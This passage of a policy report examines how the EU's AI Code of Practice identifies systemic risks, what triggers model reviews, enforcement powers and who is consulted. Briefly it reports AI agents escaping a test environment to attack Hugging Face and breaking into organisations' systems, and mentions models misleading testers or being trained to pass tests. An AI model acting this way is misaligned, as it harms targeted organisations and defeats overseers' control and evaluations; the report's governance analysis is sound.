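| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Main list | Main list | Main list | Specified |
| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Specified |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as loss of human oversight | Main list | Specified |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list, narrower | Main list | Specified |
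| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional | Example of a further risk to consider |
| Abusive images | Open question | Must be considered | Optional | Example of a further risk to consider |

The final text partly addresses the objections to the March draft. It requires developers to look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and gives discrimination and both kinds of abusive image as examples. But each developer can decide that such a risk is not systemic for its own model, which it cannot do for the four specified risks.

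An appendix to the Code treats model capabilities as a source of systemic risk, alongside propensities and the circumstances of use. The capabilities it lists include offensive cyber skills, manipulation, long-term planning, self-replication and the automation of AI research. The appendix is the closest thing in EU law to a list of capabilities of concern. Executive Order 14110 used capabilities to decide which models it covered, whereas signatories to the Code use the appendix to work out how a model could cause harm. The Code does not set a score at which a capability becomes dangerous. Signatories define their own levels of risk and add safety margins, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

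### The developers' own duty to look

Under the Code, companies do part of the consultation themselves. To find further risks, a developer gathers information from sources other than tests of its own model. It may review research and past incidents, interview experts or convene panels of them, run surveys, and consult communities that its models could affect. The chairs had already suggested such methods in November, including "participatory methods involving civil society, academia, and other relevant stakeholders".

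Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that can operate medical software. A panel of security specialists warns that criminals could use it to attack hospitals, a risk that the cyber offence category already covers. Nurses responding to a survey instead report that staff at several hospitals have begun to accept a model's dosage advice without checking it. If one model serves thousands of hospitals, the same mistake could harm patients in all of them at once. The developer would then have to decide whether this is a systemic risk to public health.

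A developer has little reason to conclude that a risk is systemic, because each additional systemic risk means more analysis, safeguards and reporting to the AI Office. The Code lets the developer choose whom to consult and how, and a literature search and a few interviews with friendly experts can be enough to meet its duty. The AI Office can question the result, but it would first have to notice that the developer had not consulted relevant people, such as nurses.

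Companies' own policies are not much more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on set categories such as weapons and cyber offence and described no process for noticing other risks. For major decisions, such as whether to pause development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". If a company commits to outside consultation in similar terms, it can consult nobody without breaking that commitment.

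The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and some companies may consult more widely than their policies require. The scores also depend on how strict the criteria are, and Stelling and Murray based these on the AI risk management proposals of SaferAI, where they worked. They partly answer this objection by calculating that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median.

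These findings also show that the Code is partly circular. In March 2025, the chairs built on the companies' frameworks, and their short list consisted mostly of categories those frameworks already covered. Companies now write their frameworks to satisfy the Code. A risk that no company had thought of in 2024 can get into the frameworks or the Code only if a developer looks for it or the AI Office raises it.

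The December draft contained performance indicators that could have made the search easier to check, but they measured little of substance. One was the percentage of identified risks for which the developer had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A developer that identified a single risk and set a level for it would have met the target. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped all the indicators and told participants not to expect them in the final version. A count of the risks that consultation added to the company's original list might have been more useful.

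### The Signatory Taskforce

The thirteen chairs finished their work when the Commission published the Code, but companies still had to settle what its wording meant in practice. The companies that signed it do this in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, membership is optional and open only to signatories, most of whom have joined. This excludes the civil society groups, academics and independent experts who commented on the drafts.

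At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. Such a clause in a developer's framework lets it go ahead with a riskier model if a competitor has already released something comparably unsafe. For example, a company might have promised not to release a model that can carry out a complete attack on a hospital network without certain safeguards. If a competitor then releases such a model without them, the company could argue that doing the same adds little danger. This may be true of one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

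The AI Office told the meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Digital Magazin (2026) adds that the AI Office had not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe. An independent security specialist would have been useful here, because every company at the meeting might want to rely on the exception.

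CADE and Digital Magazin differ on how binding the discussion was. The AI Office described how developers can study the use of a released model to improve their risk assessments. CADE presents this as a possible complement to testing before release, while Digital Magazin describes it as a new expectation and concludes that a developer that tests only once no longer meets it. CADE's reading is more cautious and closer to what both outlets report the AI Office said. Companies that did not attend, and the public, had to rely on the AI Office's report, which appeared on 3 August, more than two weeks later.

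Outside analysis can still reach the AI Office by other means. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of how to interpret the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It compares those rules with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist. But if the Code changes, the AI Office will send signatories the new text to consider and invite them to sign again, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, so a proposal to add a fifth specified risk would have to be acceptable to most of them.

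### How the standards committees work

The EU usually leaves the technical details of its product laws to standards bodies, which follow a much more formal procedure. For AI, this work is done by JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. These are associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. A company or university that wants to influence a European standard normally sends an expert to its national body's committee. That committee agrees on a national position, and a delegation takes it to JTC 21. Some European organisations for consumers, workers and small businesses can attend and comment but not vote.

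A standard then passes through several stages:

1. The national bodies agree to start work on a topic and define its scope.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft and tries to reach consensus.
3. The national bodies open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone in their countries can comment, and then submit comments and a vote.
4. The working group goes through the comments and records what it has done about each.
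5. The national bodies normally hold a final vote, in which larger countries count for more.

Consensus here means that no important interested group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. Not everyone has to agree, but the committee must try to resolve serious objections before it moves on. The chairs of the Code faced no such requirement, so they could move discrimination to the optional list within eight weeks of the last comments, although much of civil society opposed the change. In JTC 21, a few national delegations could have delayed such a change for months. They could also have kept discrimination off the mandatory list from the start.

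The worldwide standards organisations ISO and IEC have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. It also works through national delegations and public drafts, but each country has one vote whatever its size. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. CEN and CENELEC can adopt the result as a European standard, so a European list of capabilities could start from a text that China and the United States had also voted on. That would involve more countries than the Code's drafting did, but the members would probably agree more easily on a general procedure for managing risk than on a list of specific abilities with military uses.

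### If a European standard replaced the Code

The Code is a temporary arrangement until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European standard that the Commission has requested, assessed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Farrell and Emborg, who work for the think tank Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, expect one no earlier than August 2027 (*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, 2024). That may be optimistic, because the Commission's first request to CEN and CENELEC, in 2023, covered high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools but not general-purpose models. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the original April 2025 deadline even for the high-risk standards.

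A harmonised standard would have more legal force than the Code. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but the AI Office's call reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards. Under this presumption, a developer that follows the standard counts as complying with the duties it covers unless somebody shows otherwise. Omissions from the list of risks would therefore matter more in a standard than in the Code. If a standard named only the four specified risks, a developer that had tested for those four could reasonably claim to have done its duty, and the AI Office would have to prove that the developer should have looked further.

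Developers would not have to sign a standard, so Meta could follow it without endorsing the Code. Developers could no longer gain leverage by threatening to withdraw, but they would still have influence through the national committees, where large companies, unlike most small charities, can afford to send experts for years. The Signatory Taskforce would lose much of its purpose, because the standards committee would maintain the text and national bodies would vote on any amendment.

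A committee that needs several years to agree on a standard is poorly suited to maintaining a list of abilities that may change with each new model. It would do better to standardise the more stable parts of the work, such as how to run a test, how to report the result and whom a developer must consult when looking for new risks. The AI Office could then keep the list in a separate document and revise it without reopening the standard.

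## What sets off a review of a model

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice defines its own levels of unacceptable risk, but nobody checks a model against them until something triggers a review. The trigger can be the amount of compute used in training, a measured capability, a fixed date, a change to the model or its tools, an incident, or an expert's warning. Regulators need more than one of these triggers because the early ones provide little information about the danger, and waiting for the most informative ones tends to delay the review.

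### Training compute

Training compute is usually the earliest trigger because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each one performs per second and by the length of the training run in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second perform about 7 × 10²³ a day in total, so they reach 10²⁵ in just over two weeks.

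The EU has two thresholds for training compute. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations, and the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Article 52 gives the developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the higher threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission can hear of a model before training begins. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

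Compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, and more efficient training methods loosen the link further. A developer can also get more from a modestly trained model by letting it do far more computation when it answers questions, which doesn't count as training. Developers count their own training compute, and one that expects to finish at 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations can avoid a good deal of compliance work by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, with little loss of ability. The Act's recitals close one loophole by including the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

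Participants in drafting the Code could not change the 10²⁵ figure, because EU legislators had already written it into the Act. President Biden's executive order used a figure ten times as high for a similar purpose, and neither figure marks a point at which models become dangerous. The AI Office also relied on compute for the lower threshold because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains, the Office did not think it feasible to list precisely which capabilities make a model general-purpose.

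### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk when its training compute is below 10²⁵. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking account of seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
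- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
- the results of benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations measures capability directly. The two items on users could cover a model with ordinary capabilities that thousands of hospitals rely on, but nobody can count users until after release, so designation is likely to come later than the compute presumption. Designation also depends on the Commission learning about the model from its own staff or outside experts.

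Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A protein design tool that performs one narrow task would probably not qualify, however dangerous it was. Many of the models that worry Pannu and colleagues are narrow tools like this.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on tests, which the developer usually runs. Under the Code, the developer must run lighter tests, which can be automated and less thorough than the Code's full evaluations, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The developer chooses these points and explains them in its safety framework. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computation the model may use when answering, or the tools and permissions it has. If a light test gives a worrying result, the developer must look more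 closely. It must do a full assessment before release in any case.

A review can reveal a dangerous ability months before the public gets the model, but only if the developer tests for it at the right time. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly and go undetected for some time. A developer that wants to avoid finding them can set its trigger points far apart or test a version that refuses risky requests. The model's behavior may also mislead testers, and Raman and colleagues devote one of their three case studies to this problem.

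Consultation helps most with this kind of trigger, because specialists can say what a test should measure. Choosing the score that should start a review is a separate decision, which several bodies have tried to make by agreement.

### Attempts to agree on thresholds

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as somebody could check whether a model had crossed them. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would define thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025. As Raman and colleagues note, both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors and for reports on how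 those actors had been involved.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a public consultation on whether compute was a suitable basis for thresholds and what other kinds of threshold would be useful, much as NTIA had asked about open models earlier that year. Progress between the summits was slow. In January 2025, a month before the French summit, the AI governance non-profit The Future Society and its partners were still calling, in a consultation report, for governments to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary promises.

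Raman and colleagues published their own recommendations in February 2025. They cover eight categories of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination, and social and economic disruption. They recommend thresholds for some outcomes in these categories, but do not draw red lines. Their principles are more widely useful, because a regulator can use them to get from a harm to a number. Applied to the hospital attack, with invented figures, the reasoning runs like this:

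1. Describe the harm and its severity. An attack that closes several hospitals at once could kill patients, so even a low probability may be intolerable.
2. Establish a base case. Suppose that 2 of 100 amateur teams complete a practice attack with the tools they already have.
3. Distinguish a minimal increase from a substantial one. If 3 teams succeed with a model's help, the difference may be luck. If 10 succeed, the model has made success five times as common.
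4. Find a test score that corresponds to a substantial increase. Suppose that models give this much help once they can solve 60 of the 100 tasks with planted flaws.
5. Subtract a margin of safety. If better software tools could later add 15 tasks to a model's score, the threshold should be 45.

A threshold of 45 would catch many harmless models. That is acceptable if crossing it only starts a review, but would be a serious problem if crossing it stopped a release. Raman and colleagues prefer to err on the side of safety, and ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds so that governments do not wait for better data.

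Choosing the base case is the step most open to manipulation. If the base case includes AI models already on sale, each new model adds only a little to the last, but many small increases can add up to a very large one. Developers that rely on marginal-risk clauses reason this way. A regulator could prevent this by tying the base case to a fixed date, for example by using the tools available to criminals in 2023.

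Raman and colleagues want stakeholders to deliberate over thresholds, and they name 32 people who took part in their roundtable or workshop. But they say participants do not necessarily endorse the recommendations, so readers do not know whether the representatives of the hospital and the AI company would have accepted the same threshold.

### Fixed dates

When reviews happen on fixed dates, nobody has to judge whether something has happened that calls for one. Under the Code, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. Exceptions apply, for instance, if the model has not changed since the last report or the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

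When reports are due every six months, anyone can check whether one is late, so a developer can hardly claim to have missed the trigger. But it can still time its actions around the due date. If it adds a feature the week after reporting, it has almost six months before the next scheduled report, unless another trigger applies. If new dangers are equally likely to appear at any time, a six-monthly review finds them about three months after they appear, on average.

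Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture. For models, they want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If auditors had cleared a model on the assumption that it could not run programs on other computers, their conclusion would expire as soon as the model gained that ability.

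### Changes to the model or its tools

The Code takes a similar approach to each model's safety report. The developer has to update it when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code gives these examples:

- further training, new tools or more computation for answering has materially changed what the model can do;
- people use the model, or build it into other products, in materially different ways;
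- a serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new research shows that the earlier tests were misleading, or provides much better ones.

If the developer itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. This trigger can therefore prompt a review before any harm occurs, and it is the best protection against relying on a review that no longer fits the model.

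The developer decides whether a change is material, and a dozen small changes can add up to a material one even if none seems to qualify on its own. Other people can also modify the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The developer may also not know about new outside tools that its model can use.

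The drafters and the companies settled these conditions while negotiating the Code. Biologists and security specialists can improve them by saying which changes matter. A security specialist would probably worry more about an agent that gains access to hospital passwords than about one that scores five points higher on a mathematics test.

### Incidents and the first information requests

An incident shows that a danger is real, but only after it has done some damage. Signatories of the Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. After a criminal attack on a hospital, that could take months, since the attackers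 will not say which model they used and the hospital may never find out.

The EU sent its first formal questions to AI companies after incidents in the summer of 2026. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment in mid-July and attacked Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August.

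The AI Office then sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. These are binding, unlike CAISI's public request, which anyone could ignore. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for all the requests, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests to more than 30 companies. Mätzler's firm also represents AI developers in their dealings with the AI Office, so 24 August is the more reliable date.

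The Commission asked some companies about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Others had to explain how they complied with copyright law and what data they had used for training. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said about 10 companies received the security questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Mondaq counts more than 30 for copyright alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better. She also said the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models.

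Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional. Mondaq explains that companies may decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, meaning finished products. But a developer that ignores a request about an underlying model, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

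The requests reduce a weakness of every voluntary consultation, because a developer can no longer withhold an alarming test result simply by not replying. But they were a slow way to review particular models. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

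### What the Commission can do next

The AI Office normally starts with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says the Commission uses formal powers only when these are not enough. The Commission can then request information, demand access to a model for testing, require safety measures and impose fines. It can also make a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

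In July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed rules for testing models itself. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the source code and the model's weights. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. This is sensible because a developer that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them.

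If the Commission reaches preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the company has at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious harm and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

Using these powers takes skilled staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. Until these are ready, it will depend heavily on outside experts to run tests and to suggest which models need testing.

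### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in 2026 to advise the AI Office and national authorities. They do not represent their governments or employers. Corriere Comunicazioni reports that they serve renewable 24-month terms, that no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and that the Commission also sought regional and gender balance. The Act requires members to be experts in AI and independent of developers. The Brussels Times lists systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods among their subjects.

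The panel's most important power is to issue a qualified alert, an expert warning that is a recognised reason for a review. Article 90 of the Act allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk although nobody has classified it that way. An alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered on its own initiative.

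The AI Office receives the alert, and the Commission informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then designate the model, demand information, test the model or order safety measures, but Article 90 does not oblige it to act. An alert is therefore a weaker trigger than the compute presumption, which applies automatically.

An alert from the expert panel can concern almost anything its members notice. A member might read that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations has learned to move through a hospital network undetected. No compute threshold would cover that model, and its developer may not have tested for the ability. If the panel needs documents from a developer for its work, it can also ask the Commission to demand them, though the Commission decides whether to do so.

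The members' independence may limit what they notice. People who test models under contract with a developer are among the first to learn of a dangerous ability, but those contracts count against their independence and often require them to keep what they learn secret. Members who avoid such work must rely mainly on published research, which usually appears after the model is already on sale.

Several panel members have already influenced the rules. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald chaired working groups on the Code, Jassi Pannu led the biosecurity experts' list of capabilities, and seven members, including Bengio, co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AI audits. They know the subject well, but may be slow to notice a danger that their own lists omit. The Commission can also appoint panel members, without a further selection procedure, to evaluate a model. It would be better not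 to choose someone who supported the alert about that model, because they may find it hard to conclude that it isn't dangerous after all.

The Commission also appointed an Advisory Forum of 174 members from companies, universities and civil society. The Forum advises on standards and on how to apply the Act, but cannot issue a qualified alert. A nurses' organisation with evidence of a danger would therefore have to persuade the panel to issue one.

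The panel had held its first meeting by the start of August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Neither that announcement nor Mondaq's account of the first enforcement steps mentions a qualified alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that the panel has not issued any.

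### Reporting a discovery before it causes harm

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (the US proposal of June 2024) would let many more people raise an alarm. It adapts a practice from computer security, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to repair the flaw before the public hears of it. The proposal has three roles:

- Finders discover that a model has a dangerous ability. They may be developers, government testers or independent researchers.
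- A coordinator inside the US government receives their reports, some compulsory and some voluntary, and passes on the important ones.
- Defenders, mostly government agencies organised into groups by type of risk, investigate and prepare a response.

Suppose an independent researcher finds that a model can break into a common brand of hospital scanner. At present she might publish the finding, which would also inform criminals, or write to a developer that has no procedure for handling such reports. Under the proposal, developers would have to set up a clear way to receive her report, and the coordinator would alert the agency responsible for hospitals. The hospitals could then disconnect or repair their scanners before the finding became public.

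The comparison with software flaws is imperfect. A manufacturer can end the danger by repairing the flaw, but a developer can't easily remove an ability from a model, especially once people have downloaded its weights. Defenders therefore have to strengthen whatever the model might attack. This is feasible for scanners but much harder when the threat is a virus with no vaccine.

The proposal also assumes that good tests exist. Without them, a coordinator could receive hundreds of reports and have no sound way to rank them. It recommends that NIST or a non-governmental body work with developers and outside experts to develop a common language for reports, including a method for sorting them by urgency. Consultation would then help decide which discoveries deserve a response, which is easier than predicting which discoveries anyone might make.

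The AI Office opened several reporting channels in August 2026. People who work with developers can securely report possible violations of the Act, and companies that build on other firms' models can report infringements. A model's ability to attack a scanner is not in itself a violation, so these channels are not meant for reporting it. The researcher could write to a member of the Scientific Panel, but that member would still have to persuade the panel before anything formal happened.

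### One model and six triggers

A hypothetical developer that has signed the Code trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes 29 days on the 20,000 chips described above. The developer has promised to look more closely at any model that solves at least 60 of the 100 tasks with planted flaws. It releases the model after a full assessment, on day 120 from the start of training.

| Day | Event | Trigger | What reviewers learn |
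|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | The developer settles its training plan | Training compute | The model will be large |
| 29 | A light test gives a score of 63 | Measured capability | The model can find many flaws |
| 200 | The developer plans to let the model operate other computers | Change to the tools | With the new tools, it scores 80 |
| 230 | The Scientific Panel sends an alert about a researcher's finding | Expert warning | With a free outside tool, it can cross a hospital network unnoticed |
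| 260 | Criminals use it to shut down a hospital | Incident | The danger is real |
| 302 | Six months have passed since release | Fixed date | Nothing that the incident had not already shown |

Training compute is the earliest trigger, 89 days before any test, but there is nothing to examine at that point, so the Commission can only prepare. The light test gives the first evidence of danger, and the alert is the last chance to prevent the attack. If the Commission spends as long on the alert as on the replies to its August requests, it will not finish before the attack.

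Suppose a rival's better training method produces the same abilities with a tenth of the compute. Training its model takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's higher threshold. In principle the Act still covers the model, because any model that matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones legally counts as posing systemic risk. But the Act prescribes no test for this, so a rival that runs none can say it did not know. Without the classification, the rival does not have to follow the Code's trigger points, update a safety report or report twice a year. The first trigger for a review is then the alert on day 230, or the attack if no researcher happens to look.

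In the EU, the compute figure thus decides whether most of the other triggers apply. The AI Office could depend on it less if every developer of a model above 10²³ operations had to run a short automated test for a few capabilities of concern. That would probably need a change in the law, since the Act requires such evaluations only for models with systemic risk. With such a test in place, the AI Office would have received the rival's score of 63 within days of the end of training, before the model left the company.

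## Who is consulted, and whether it changes the result

A short automated test for every large model would cover only a few capabilities, and the people a regulator consults would help choose which capabilities to test. Critics often call these people unrepresentative but can mean different things by the word.

### Three meanings of representativeness

Suppose a regulator sets up a panel on the danger that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals. The panel represents the population affected if its members resemble the people who might need a hospital, for example in age, income and region. It represents the interests at stake if someone on it argues for each group that stands to gain or lose, including patients, hospital managers, software makers and the AI developers whose releases a new rule could delay. It represents the knowledge needed if its members together understand every stage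 of an attack, from the theft of passwords to the failure of hospital machines.

A panel can be strong in one respect and weak in others. A hundred citizens chosen at random would resemble the population, but might include nobody who has defended a network. They might also leave out the people with the most to lose. If one person in a thousand depends on a dialysis machine, the chance that a panel of 100 includes no such patient is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Ten security specialists would have the knowledge, but might all work for firms that sell protection against attacks. A committee with one delegate from each interested group would hear every side, but the patients' delegate might be a lawyer who hasn't been inside a hospital for years.

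Critics of the EU's AI consultations mostly complain about whose interests are represented, while officials mostly respond by discussing who has the relevant knowledge. Galvagna (2023) raised both problems in *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, arguing that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to decide questions about fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how much more often a hiring tool rejects women than men, but has no special knowledge of how large a difference the law should allow.

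### Who sits on the standards committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part or whom others described as members. Its investigation, *Bias baked in* (2025), identifies 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together make 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

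The campaigners saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That is optimistic, because consultants can use their membership to impress customers. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the campaigners missed 57 people, and companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of the committee. But the Commission did not dispute that industry had the majority. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that there were clearly more civil society experts than for other safety laws.

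In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different picture to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that a group within JTC 21 sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission did not say how many members had answered, and only people with a login to the committee's online platform can see the results.

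The two counts may describe much the same committee. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry, and company staff alone made up only 38% of its sample. If enough consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, both majorities could be correct. Consultants on the committee do not have to name their clients publicly, so it is hard to tell which label fits them better.

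The AI Office published some figures on who answered its first consultation on the Code of Practice. CEPIC (2024), a trade association for picture agencies, reported the breakdown of the 427 respondents after attending the opening plenary. Corporate Europe Observatory examined some of the national committees that send delegations to JTC 21.

| Group | Industry | Academia and research | Civil society |
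|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found online) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French national AI committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British national AI committee (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Consultation on the Code (427 respondents) | 32% | 13% | 16% |

The consultation on the Code looks the most balanced, but another quarter of its respondents were copyright holders. They had good reason to reply, since the Code also covers copyright, but few of them were likely to know much about cyberattacks or pathogens. The AI Office's total number of responses is therefore a poor guide to how many useful answers it received on dangerous capabilities.

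A count of members can also hide who does the work. An official on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people keep track of the drafts and at most five write them. A company with branches in several countries can join each country's national body. One long-serving expert watched people from seven countries express very similar opinions, then realised they all had the same line manager. The expert was anonymous, but Camille Dornier, who used to follow the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described the same practice under her own name.

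### Access to the drafting of the Code

The complaint about the Code is more about unequal access than about how many organisations were consulted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Model developers met the chairs in their own workshops, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited. The other 350 or so organisations attended crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. This is a poor way to learn about a danger that most participants have overlooked, because a question about it may get too few votes to be taken up.

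The AI Office had promised all participants minutes of the developers' workshops, but the campaigners' sources said they never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 said the groups were told at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained of the opposite problem. In a meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Developers did make up fewer than one in ten of the organisations, but they were the only group that could regularly question the chairs and explain their objections in person.

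*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had used the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's description of the process, in which developers have dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary meetings. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave the campaigners a better defence of the arrangement. He said that the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all, so the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which civil society was included and developers got direct access.

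The complaints continued until the Code was finished. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end. After publication, CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, said in *AI Act* (2025) that the burden on developers was still disproportionate. Complaints from both sides do not show that the Code was balanced, since each side had reason to ask for more whatever the chairs decided.

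### Why some groups are missing

A patients' association can be absent from a consultation even if nobody excluded it. It may not have heard about the consultation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the limited role of academics and civil society in JTC 21 partly to a lack of awareness and resources. An association that does hear about a consultation still needs a reason to make it a priority. A developer that faces an expensive new test will reply, while a million patients who each face a slightly higher risk may all leave it to somebody else.

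Taking part in standards work also takes money and time. Members of JTC 21 typically pay their own travel and hotel bills, and an expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. Some company representatives had been doing this work for twenty years. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation described attending the meetings and collecting her members' views as a full-time job.

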